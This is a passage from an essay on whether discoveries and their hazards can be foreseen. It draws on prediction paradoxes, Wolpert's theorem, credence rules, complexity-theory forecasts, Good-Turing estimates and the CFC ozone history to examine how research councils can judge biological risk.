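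Gijsbers's argument seems to work only if the inside machine has to finish the procedure before it acts. If the machine must act by noon and the external predictor has no deadline, the predictor can calculate what the machine will have done by then. Syrakos similarly points out that Turing's theorem limits what we can find out about whether a program will ever stop, but with enough computing power we could still work out the program's state after a trillion steps.

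An external predictor would be no use to a research council in any case, because as soon as it warned the council, it would be affecting the world it was predicting.

### Whether the paradox matters

Syrakos thinks the paradox shows very little. He compares it to asking someone to predict whether a square on a sheet of paper will be filled or empty, but they must fill it in to answer "empty" and leave it blank to answer "filled". They fail because the rules make every answer wrong.

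He also gives a mathematical version. The equation x − 1 = 0 has the solution x = 1. But suppose we have to announce our answer, y, by adding it to the right-hand side, which changes the equation to x − 1 = y. The announcement is correct only if y = x, which would require −1 = 0. The contradiction comes from having to announce the answer this way, since the original equation was easy to solve. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something correctly while acting to make the prediction false.

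He seems to be right that this is no evidence against strict laws of nature. But the paradox has some practical importance, because people usually issue warnings to change what happens. Suppose a reviewer predicts that a redesigned bacterium will spread through soil, and the council refuses the grant. The bacterium never exists, so the prediction is false, although the warning may have done what the reviewer wanted.

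The reviewer can avoid this problem by predicting only that if somebody makes this bacterium and releases it, it will spread. The council's refusal does not make that statement false. Most useful hazard judgments have this conditional form, so a reviewer can use them to guide a decision without having to predict the decision.

### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general result that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to answer a question and that then answers yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, someone can set up the device so that it is guaranteed to answer correctly whether the quantity has that value. He proved that for every inference device there is at least one quantity it cannot infer.

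The proof resembles the paradox of predictability. Suppose we define a quantity to be "yes" when the device answers no and "no" when the device answers yes. If the device is then asked whether the quantity is "yes", either answer is wrong.

The theorem assumes that the device always gives an answer, that the answer is itself a fact about the universe, and that inferring something means being certain to get it right. It assumes no particular laws of physics. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the theorem holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, or if the device can calculate things no ordinary computer could.

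A second device may be able to infer a quantity that the first cannot. But two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if people can set them up independently. Suppose we ask device A, "Will B answer yes?" and device B, "Will A answer no?" At least one of them must be wrong. If A answers yes and is right, then B also answers yes, which is wrong because A did not answer no. If A answers no and is right, then B also answers no, which is wrong because A did answer no.

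Two rival laboratories might each have an AI system that forecasts the other's results. Both systems may be right most of the time, but they cannot both be guaranteed to answer every question about each other correctly.

Wolpert's earlier *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* concludes that no computer can be sure of predicting the future faster than it happens, even with an unlimited head start. This also applies to people, working alone or in groups, with whatever machines they build. Astronomers can still predict eclipses, because the result is about a computer that must answer every question correctly. The quantity in the proof above is also artificial, so we cannot infer from it that pathogens, or any other particular subject, are unpredictable.

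### An AI forecaster in three positions

How these results apply to an AI forecaster depends on who sees its forecasts and how much it knows compared with the researchers whose work it forecasts.

Suppose first that the system publishes a probability p that a certain laboratory will create a dangerous virus within five years. If nobody saw the forecast, the probability would be 60%. Publishing it makes funders more cautious and reduces the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5p. If the system publishes 60%, the true probability falls to 30%, so the forecast is wrong. But if it publishes 40%, the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the forecast is correct.

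The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reactions do not make it jump suddenly as the forecast changes. To find it, the forecaster must also know how people will react, which may be the hardest part.

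A council's decisions can produce such a jump. Suppose the council cancels the work if the published probability is at least 50% and otherwise lets it continue. If the true probability is 5% when the council cancels the work and 60% when the work continues, no single published number can be correct. The system could instead publish both figures as conditional predictions, and both could be right.

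Suppose the system's developers keep its forecasts secret. Researchers cannot react to a forecast they have not seen, though a rival with a similar system and the same data might work it out, as in Scriven's version of the paradox. But a forecast kept secret from the council cannot help it, and if a few council members read the forecast and refuse a grant because of it, the forecast has affected the research. Secrecy is most useful for testing a forecaster, since the developers can compare its secret forecasts with what researchers later find.

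In the third position, the AI system is far ahead of the researchers it predicts. It may have already worked out most of the biology that people would otherwise discover over the next fifty years. This is plausible, since AI systems have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. Such a system could often foresee what human researchers would find, much as a teacher can foresee what students will find in an exercise. None of the theorems rules this out, because the system predicts other people's results.

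But the system can do this only because it has made the discoveries itself. Until then, MacIntyre's argument about radically new concepts applied to it as much as to anyone else. The council's original problem therefore arises earlier, when somebody has to decide whether to let the system explore that part of biology before anyone, including the system, knows what it will find.

A forecast of the full content of a dangerous discovery would include whatever makes the discovery dangerous to know. If it explains how to make a new pathogen, anyone who steals the forecast has the instructions, even if no laboratory has ever done the work. This would be true even if the system did not understand what it was predicting. A machine that calculated every letter of a paper due to appear in 2060 would have produced the paper, and a biologist could read it.

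This applies more to misuse than to accidents. A computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker, so if the only danger is that an organism might escape, a full forecast could let people learn about the organism safely, without making it. That holds only if nobody who reads the file wants to make the organism.

### Partial forecasts

A forecaster can avoid much of this danger by withholding details. It could report, for example, whether a line of research is likely to produce a pathogen that could kill more than a million people, without describing the pathogen. That yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, while the genome of a typical bacterium is millions of letters long. A malicious reader might still learn which line of research to pursue, but would not learn the pathogen's design from the answer.

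The council would then have to decide whether to believe a warning without seeing the reasons for it. It could ask for more detail, but the detail that would convince an expert might also help someone make the pathogen. It could instead consider how accurate the system's earlier forecasts had been, since AI forecasts of research can be tested.

Popper's proofs and Wolpert's theorem both allow partial forecasts. A system might correctly predict that its own search for new antibiotics will finish by Friday and find between ten and fifty candidates, without knowing what any of them will be. It might also be right nineteen times out of twenty about whether proposed experiments will work. The results show that each predictor has something it cannot foresee with certainty, but they do not show that this includes the discoveries that could do the most harm.

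## Putting probabilities on answers nobody has yet

Popper's and Wolpert's proofs limit predictors that must be certain, but a research council rarely needs certainty. It may fund a project if the chance of disaster is one in a billion and refuse if the chance is one in ten. A reviewer can help by giving the council a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability.

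### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Suppose a reviewer has a credence of 0.30 that a redesigned bacterium would spread through soil if it escaped. Next month a laboratory will test it in sealed tanks. The reviewer thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the bacterium will thrive in the tanks, which would raise the credence to 0.90, and a 0.75 chance that it will die out, which would lower the credence to 0.10. The expected value of next month's credence is

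0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30,

which is the credence the reviewer has now.

This is no coincidence. Let H be the claim that the bacterium would spread, and E the result that it thrives in the tanks. H can be true with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

If the reviewer plans to adopt whichever of those two conditional credences fits the test result, the right-hand side is also the expected value of the reviewer's later credence. Today's credence must therefore equal that expected value. The same reasoning works for any number of possible results.

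Popper was partly right that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. If the reviewer were sure that the test would raise the credence to 0.90, the credence should already be 0.90. But the reviewer can know what each result would mean without knowing which result will come.

The council can use the rule to catch mistakes. A reviewer who gives a danger 30%, and adds that further research is bound to make it look worse, should already be giving it more than 30%. The rule also limits the probability a reviewer can give to an alarming result. If a reviewer's credence is 1%, the chance that new evidence will raise it to 90% is at most 1 in 90, or about 1.1%, and it is that high only if every other result would reduce the credence to zero. Someone who thinks a danger unlikely should therefore expect most studies to be mildly reassuring, with a small chance of one that is very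 alarming.

The rule applies only if the reviewer expects to reason properly from the result, so it doesn't cover somebody who expects to be drunk tomorrow or to give in to pressure from a sponsor. The reviewer must also be able to list the possible results beforehand.

Once a question has been posed, people can often list its possible answers. If the question is how far the bacterium would spread in a year, a reviewer might give 0.70 to "not at all", 0.20 to "less than a kilometre", 0.08 to "between one and ten kilometres" and 0.02 to "further than that". One of these answers has to be true, so the reviewer already has a credence in the true answer without having discovered anything.

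### Unproved theorems

That derivation assumed that the reviewer was waiting for an observation. Mathematicians often change their minds just by thinking for longer, and ordinary probability theory does not handle this well. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Anyone who is certain of the rules must therefore be certain of the digit, even if they have never calculated it.

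"Logical Induction" describes a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, using an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, which are its probabilities, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, very roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

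For example, suppose the reasoner prices every share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell the reasoner one share for each digit. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would pay out an average of 10 cents per share and keep 40. If the reasoner then cut the price to 5 cents, traders would buy shares and make an average of 5 cents on each. The reasoner can avoid these losses only by settling on a price of about 10 cents, which is also the common-sense estimate for a digit nobody has worked out.

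Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that meets it learns many patterns in which statements are true, often long before it could check the statements themselves. They also proved a version of the expected-credence rule. Over time, the gap between the probability the reasoner gives a statement now and the probability it expects to give it later shrinks to zero. So a mathematician in 1993 could be fairly confident of Fermat's Last Theorem without making a logical error, even though the theorem was either provable or not all along.

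But these guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their account "ultimately impractical". It would not have told anyone in 2016 what credence to have in the Riemann hypothesis, one of their opening examples of a conjecture with a good deal of evidence behind it. (Anthropic has since proved a generalised version, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions.)

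Logical induction also needs a formal language to start from. This is less restrictive in arithmetic than it sounds, because a new concept is often an abbreviation for a long string of old symbols, so logical induction already assigns probabilities to statements whose point nobody has noticed yet. Biology has no such language, and nobody in 1800 could have assigned a probability to every statement about genes, because people had no way to write most of them down.

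### Williams's likelihoods

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, offers a small test of whether the probabilities people assign to unproved claims are any good. Its most famous open question is whether P equals NP, meaning roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2019 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his own probabilities for this and other open conjectures. He warned, in a passage quoted in a Computer Science Stack Exchange thread, that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more. Such lists are rare, and the blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) noted that data on problems other than P versus NP was scant.

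In 2026 OpenAI's models settled several of the field's main questions. They proved the Unique Games Conjecture, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, showed that L = BPL and found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reprints Williams's table, which has no entry for Unique Games or matrix multiplication but covers the other two subjects.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each involving three of the variables, a computer has to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, there is some c > 0 for which every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. The strong version, SETH, is the claim that no algorithm does much better than 2ⁿ steps once each condition may involve enough variables.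 A further version, NSETH, extends this to computers given the best possible hints for showing that no choice works.

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and the same problem with any fixed number of variables per condition, in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that this refutes both ETH and SETH. The algorithm also refutes NSETH, since a computer that is given hints could ignore them and run the same algorithm.

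The remaining entry is the claim that L and RL differ, to which Williams gave 5%. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and RL is the class it can solve with equally little memory if it may also flip coins. OpenAI proved that the two classes are the same, and that both equal BPL, which allows a slightly looser use of coin flips. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released the proof in October, and noted in *Complexity and Lean* (2026) a version in the proof-checking language Lean about a week later.

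The Brier score measures how far credences were from the truth. We subtract each claim's outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) from its credence, square the difference, and average the squares over all the claims. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Claim | Williams's credence | Outcome in 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.70 | false | 0.4900 |
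| SETH | 0.25 | false | 0.0625 |
| NSETH | 0.15 | false | 0.0225 |
| L ≠ RL | 0.05 | false | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.144** |

A score of 0.144 is clearly better than guessing, but a single algorithm refuted three of the four claims. If we count only ETH and L ≠ RL, the score is 0.246, which is hardly better than a coin flip. We can't learn much about anyone's judgment from two independent results.

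The sample is also biased toward false claims, because a claim that something is hard to compute can be refuted quickly but usually takes much longer to prove. Refuting ETH took one algorithm, whereas proving it would have required showing that no possible algorithm is fast enough, which would also have shown that P ≠ NP. Fortnow made the general point in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), replying to Emanuele Viola's stated belief that P = NP. A forecaster who gave every such claim a 10% chance of being true would score an excellent 0.01 on this table, but might do terribly once somebody settles the rest.

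### What Williams's numbers imply about P and NP

If ETH is true, then P ≠ NP, so Williams's 80% for P ≠ NP in the table includes the 70% for ETH. The other 10% is for the possibility that P ≠ NP but ETH is false, which leaves 20% for P = NP.

Now ETH has turned out to be false. That eliminates the 70% and leaves 10% against 20%, so the credence in P ≠ NP should drop to 1/3. This fits the expected-credence rule, because in 2019 there was a 70% chance of learning that P ≠ NP was certain and a 30% chance of ending up at 1/3:

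0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80.

Someone who shared Williams's credences wouldn't necessarily now think that P probably equals NP, because they have learned how ETH failed as well as that it failed. OpenAI's algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. If we thought this narrow kind of failure was much more likely when P ≠ NP than when P = NP, our credence in P ≠ NP would end up higher than 1/3. But to calculate it, we would need Williams's credences for different ways ETH could fail, and the table doesn't include them.

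### What other experts expected

Quanta Magazine (2015) had already quoted Williams as believing SETH was false and saying that there was no consensus. Seto, who works on algorithms for such problems, also believed it was false, admitted to having no real grounds for this, and won a research grant to try to refute it. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) was more cautious. It argued that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, and SETH lasted another ten years.

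The Unique Games Conjecture divided people more evenly. The conjecture is that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding values that satisfy even 1% is as hard as any problem in NP. Barak wrote in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that experts had no consensus on whether it was true. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it since about 2009, never doubted it, though many colleagues did.

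Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Fortnow, had also predicted when the proof would come. In 2006 he expected it by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he expected it by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he predicted it by 2046, and it arrived within months. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) says this last forecast was right only literally, because Gasarch had been thinking of ten to twenty years.

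ETH had to be true or false, so all these people had the right answer among the possibilities. Matrix multiplication shows that when a question has more than two possible answers, people can leave out the right one.

### The exponent that few people considered

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians wanted to know the smallest possible exponent. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, 2026) lists the records. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.807 in 1969, others reached 2.376 in 1990, and the next 36 years of work lowered it only to 2.371. The smallest exponent could not be less than 2, since the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better, at least when we count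 arithmetic operations.

Suppose that in 2025 someone gave a 75% probability to the exponent being exactly 2 and spread the other 25% evenly between 2 and 2.371. The range from 2.24 to 2.26 would have received only about 1.3%. The October result then ruled out everything above 2.25, which removed about 8 percentage points. Rescaling the rest to add up to 100% raised the probability of exactly 2 from 75% to about 82%. This person had followed the rules of probability and become more confident in the wrong answer a month before the proof.

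A worse problem is that spreading credence evenly over a range gives each exact number in it zero credence, and under the ordinary rules no evidence can raise a credence from zero. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend avoiding credences of 0 and 1 for anything that hasn't been proved or disproved, but a forecaster can follow that advice only by picking out particular numbers in advance.

Gasarch suggests guessing that the final answer will be a "pretty" number. For matrix multiplication, the old record of 2.371177 was too ugly to be final, and 2.25 seemed plausible. The approach worked there, but it doesn't always. For a version of the shortest-route problem, the best method once guaranteed routes at most 1.5 times the shortest possible length, and some people thought 1.5 was optimal until a 2020 result improved on it by 1/10³⁶. In October 2026, researchers using an Anthropic model also refuted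 half-century-old conjectures that two other problems need essentially n² and n³ steps, by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Even after the October result, Gasarch would have predicted either that somebody would improve on 2.25 or that nobody would for a long time, according to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). It never occurred to Gasarch that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. A complete list of outcomes can still include the most important one only as part of a broad category. Here, the second option covered a proof of optimality, since such a proof means that nobody will ever improve on 2.25, but Gasarch gave that proof no separate probability.

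### Something else

When people cannot list all the answers, they can add "something else" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis. It makes the credences add up to 1, but it causes trouble as soon as there is evidence to take into account.

Suppose the plants in the laboratory's sealed tanks suddenly die. Before looking at how they died, the staff assign a probability of 0.60 to a common fungus, 0.30 to a toxin that the bacterium is known to make and 0.10 to something else. They then find that every plant died within two days. Suppose the probability of such a quick death is 0.05 if the fungus was the cause and 0.02 if the toxin was. To update their credences, the staff multiply each one by the probability of a quick death given that cause, then divide each product by the total. The products are 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 for the fungus and 0.30 × 0.02 =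 0.006 for the toxin.

The staff still need the probability of a quick death if the cause is something else. Their credence in "something else" falls from 10% to about 3% if that probability is 0.01, but rises to 58% if it is 0.50. The right figure would be an average over all the causes nobody has thought of, weighted by how probable each one is. The staff cannot calculate it because they don't know what those causes are. They can guess, but their final credence then depends on the guess.

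The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended avoiding the catch-all by comparing only the hypotheses that somebody has stated. Here, the fungus ends up five times as probable as the toxin, whatever probability the staff give "something else". That is enough if they only need to decide which to treat first. It doesn't help a council worried mainly about a mechanism nobody has thought of, because the comparison leaves out the catch-all, which covers that possibility and the chance that a safety calculation contains a mistake.

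The catch-all also limits the expected-credence rule. If a biologist thinks of a new cause of death, the staff have to move credence to it from "something else" and perhaps from the other causes too. They may not have included "a colleague thinks of a new cause" among the possible results, and even if they did, they could not have said how it would change their credence in the fungus. This situation is not rare, since scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs.

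### Counting surprises

People can estimate how often the unknown turns up without describing it. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking.

Suppose a safety office has records of 200 laboratory incidents and has sorted them by cause. There are 40 causes in all, and 12 of them have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is the number of causes seen once divided by the number of incidents:

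12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or 6%.

This is reasonable because exactly 12 of the 200 incidents, or 6%, had a cause that occurred only once. Each of those 12 would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199. The next incident should be much like the ones already recorded, so the chance that it will be a surprise is also about 6%.

The main assumption is that the next incident will be much like the previous 200. They must all come from the same source, with the same chances, and one incident must not make another more likely. If the laboratory changes its work, the old figure may be of little use. The sample also has to be reasonably large, and even with 200 incidents the true chance could easily be several percentage points higher or lower than the estimate.

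The office must also sort incidents consistently, because the estimate depends on the categories it uses. Very broad or very narrow categories make the estimate of little use for judging safety. If the office puts every incident under "human error" or "equipment failure", every cause will have occurred more than once, and the estimate will be zero. If it describes each incident in so much detail that no two are alike, the estimate will be 100%.

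In complexity theory, the source of new results recently changed. In *NP is Hard*, Fortnow argued against expecting P = NP partly because most theorems had come out the way people expected, with no major surprises since the early 1990s. This resembles a Good-Turing estimate: surprises had been rare, so the next result would probably not be one. The argument was sensible in 2018, when people were producing nearly all the results. In October 2026, AI systems refuted ETH and several other long-standing conjectures. By 4 November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next, apart from doubting that it would settle P versus NP on its own. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that, according to Aaronson, researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself.

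Rescher, who contrasted undiscovered knowledge with undiscovered oil, would probably object to the whole method. He argues that we cannot work out what share of nature we understand, because we would have to use our existing science to judge how complete that science is, which is circular.

The Good-Turing estimate avoids part of this objection because the safety office can use it without knowing how many causes exist. But Rescher is right that the estimate cannot measure how much remains undiscovered, since the missing 6% could consist of 60 unknown causes that each account for 0.1% of incidents, or of 60,000 that each account for 0.0001%. The office also has to recognise new causes. If understanding one takes a concept that nobody has yet, the staff may file the incident under "human error" and never notice that its cause was new.

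A more serious limitation for a research council is that the estimate does not measure harm. A new way to crack a flask and a new way to start an epidemic each count as one surprise. Suppose none of the office's 40 causes, each new when it first occurred, led to a catastrophe. If one new cause in a thousand were catastrophic, the chance of seeing none in 40 would still be 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. The council therefore cannot tell from the records whether the rate is one in a thousand or zero. If such a catastrophe would kill a million people, then with a 0.06 chance of a new cause, the difference between those rates is 0.06 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 60 expected deaths per future incident.

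## Which hazard judgments the argument rules out

A research council cannot tell from a safety record how bad the next surprise will be, but many hazard judgments don't depend on surprises. We can tell whether Popper's argument undermines a particular judgment by asking what someone would have to know to make it.

"This bacterium is dangerous" and "this bacterium is safe" are both too vague to match to a type of claim in this table. The reviewer first has to split each of them into narrower claims, and can then look up the type of each one.

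| What the reviewer would have to know | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A physical limit | "The bacterium cannot grow faster than its food supply allows." | Survives, and covers discoveries nobody has made, provided its premises are right. |
| A possibility | "A bacterium that digests this plastic can exist." | Survives. Known science may support it before anyone can build the bacterium. |
| The consequence of a stated result | "If the bacterium escapes and thrives in soil, it will crowd out microbes that crops need." | Survives, but leaves open whether the bacterium will escape or thrive. |
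| The answer to a posed question | "The bacterium will thrive in soil." | Survives. Biologists can give it a credence now and test it. |
| A pace | "Somebody will build the bacterium within ten years." | Survives. The evidence is how well people have made such forecasts before. |
| The content of ideas nobody has had | "Nothing anyone discovers later will turn this bacterium into a danger." | Fails, unless a physical limit happens to cover it. |

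"Survives" means only that Popper's argument gives us no reason to think the claim is unknowable. The claim may still be false or poorly supported. "Fails" means that nobody can support the claim by examining the relevant ideas, because nobody has had them yet, although the claim could still turn out to be true.

Splitting a judgment into its separate claims is most useful when the judgment is that something is safe. "This bacterium is safe" usually combines "none of the dangers we checked is real" with "there are no other dangers". A reviewer may have spent months checking the first claim and have no evidence for the second.

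### If this works, that harm follows

The third row of the table contains a conditional hazard judgment, which the reviewer can make from existing biology without predicting whether the bacterium will thrive. Similarly, anyone who heard MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker describe a wheel could have worked out that a loaded cart might run someone over.

A judgment that crops will suffer if a bacterium escapes and thrives gives no information about whether the bacterium will do so. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the crops will suffer if it does, and knows of no other way it could harm them. The probability of harm is then 0.9% if the bacterium has a 1% chance of escaping and thriving, and 45% if it has a 50% chance.

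The council can sometimes do without that probability. Suppose a project has a probability p of producing a microbe that makes a new drug. If it succeeds, the drug will save 2,000 lives, but there will also be a 1% chance of an escape that kills a million people, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths. The expected number of lives saved is

p × (2,000 − 10,000) = −8,000p,

which is negative for every p above zero. A council that expects the project to succeed and a council that expects it to fail should both refuse. This works because the benefit and the harm depend on the same condition. It doesn't work if a failed experiment could also hurt people or teach researchers something useful, or if another laboratory would do the work anyway.

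If people can observe whether the condition holds, the council can also pay for the work in stages. It could fund tests in sealed tanks and stop the project if the bacterium thrives there.

Some conditional judgments are empty. "If this research gives us a doomsday weapon, the result will be a disaster" is true of any research, whether on tulips or viruses. A useful condition describes something people could recognise before any harm occurs. Other judgments leave a condition out. The claim about crops, for example, assumes that nobody will find a virus that kills the bacterium. The reviewer can add "unless somebody finds a way to kill it", but each such exception makes the judgment easier to defend and less informative.

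The accuracy of a reviewer's conditional warnings is also hard to measure. If the council heeds a warning and refuses the grant, the condition may never hold, and nobody learns whether the reviewer was right. Most of the warnings that can be checked are ones the council did not believe, and these are probably not typical.

### The refrigerant that passed its tests

The best-known case of an unconceived mechanism began with an attempt to make refrigerators safer. Household refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulfur dioxide, and leaks killed families in their sleep. According to EBSCO, General Motors' Frigidaire division asked the chemist Thomas Midgley early in 1930 for a gas that cooled as well as the existing ones but was nontoxic and nonexplosive. According to Invention & Technology, Midgley and a colleague, Albert Henne, made a series of compounds and tested their boiling points,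 flammability and toxicity. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon, the first commercial chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society that year by inhaling some and blowing out a candle.

Nobody has overturned those results, and for its users Freon was a great improvement on sulfur dioxide. But people later released far more of it than a few refrigerators would have leaked. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* reports that releases of the two main CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s, by which time manufacturers were also using them in spray cans.

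In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured the chlorofluorocarbon CFC-11 in the air from England to Antarctica, using an extremely sensitive detector he had invented. He found that the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as manufacturers had ever made. In 1973 he wrote that the presence of chlorofluorocarbons "constitutes no conceivable hazard" (quoted in Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019, *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*).

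That same year the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland asked what would eventually happen to the gas. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland explains how he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, worked out the answer. They first checked the usual ways in which the lower atmosphere gets rid of a gas. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out gases that dissolve well, and natural chemicals in the air oxidise almost anything with a carbon–hydrogen bond. None of these works on CFC-11. It therefore drifts about until it reaches a height of 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

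Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second removes an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule, and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something else removes it. The ozone layer shields life on the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. Rowland and Molina published their warning in 1974.

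Rowland was answering a posed question, and later measurements supported the answer. He calculated that CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years in the atmosphere, or up to 75 years using other researchers' figures. By 1995 the best estimate from measurements was 50 years.

### What the first assessors could have asked

Midgley and Henne could have asked where the gas would go after it leaked and what would break it down, since both questions use only concepts that chemists had in 1930. They also knew that the gas was unusually stable, because its stability was part of what made it safe in a kitchen.

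Somebody who had read the published research by the mid-1930s could have wondered whether refrigerants would carry chlorine up to the ozone layer. According to a University at Albany timeline, scientists were measuring ozone regularly in the 1920s, and Sydney Chapman published a theory of the ozone layer in 1930. In 1934 the British chemists Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville published experiments on how chlorine breaks down ozone in light.

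But they could not have settled the matter. Even in 1971, Lovelock found only about 70 molecules of CFC-11 per trillion molecules of air in the northern hemisphere, and no instrument of the 1930s could have detected so little. Nobody proposed a self-repeating cycle of ozone destruction in the atmosphere until 1950, when David Bates and Marcel Nicolet described one involving hydrogen compounds.

For the most part, then, people could have asked about the danger of CFCs but did not, and Popper's argument does not explain why. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* classes the danger before 1974 as "ignorance", meaning that people did not know of the impact and so could not give it a probability. The agency also allows that people may have missed important clues before then. That is easy to believe now because we know which clues mattered, but in 1930 the question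 about ozone would have been one of thousands that somebody could have asked about the gas. Cousins and colleagues argue that nobody can identify all of a chemical's possible effects because there are infinitely many. That may exaggerate the number, but there are certainly more than any laboratory can test.

An assessor who fails to think of a danger cannot tell whether a cleverer colleague would have thought of it or whether it depends on a concept that nobody has. In either case, the assessor can honestly report only that the known tests found nothing.

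### Uses that nobody can list

A harmless thing may also become harmful because somebody finds a new use for it. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2013) asks us to name all the uses of a screwdriver. We can drive a screw with it, open a tin of paint, stab somebody, or tie it to a stick to spear fish and then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He therefore concludes that no step-by-step procedure can list them all or search reliably for a new one.

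Old parts also acquire new uses in evolution. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* gives the example of early fish whose lungs helped them breathe and incidentally affected their buoyancy. In many of their descendants, the lungs became swim bladders, which control buoyancy. Engineers also find new uses for existing parts. In a story said to be true, the designers of an early tractor kept mounting its huge engine on frames that broke, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame.

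Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, contrast such cases with physics. Before a billiards shot, a physicist can specify every position and momentum the balls could have, then use Newton's laws to calculate which ones they will have. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists cannot do this for evolution, because the relevant properties keep changing. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) applies the idea to human decisions. If P(t) is the set of things that are possible for a person at time t, the person's situation is open-ended when P(t + 1) contains something that P(t) does not.

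Trying every possibility is not practical either. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. Kauffman imagines all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe making such proteins as fast as physics could allow, and calculates that making each protein once would take 10³⁹ times the age of the universe. That figure seems to be a mistake, since the same assumptions give about 10¹¹⁹, but the search is impractical either way.

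The screwdriver argument is logically weaker than it looks. A computer can print every possible English sentence in order of length, and the output will include every use that English can describe. The difficulty is telling the real uses from the nonsense. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same idea, that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce how life will evolve. This doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can list the uses. For example, no program can list all the programs that never stop, but mathematicians regularly prove things about that set. Scientific American also goes too far when it suggests that probabilities are meaningless without a complete list of outcomes. People can add a catch-all outcome to the list, even if its probability is rough.

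The remaining part of Kauffman's argument is that nobody has a reliable way to recognise new uses in advance. This rules out the claim that a reviewer has considered every way people could misuse a redesigned bacterium, but the reviewer can still describe some of them.

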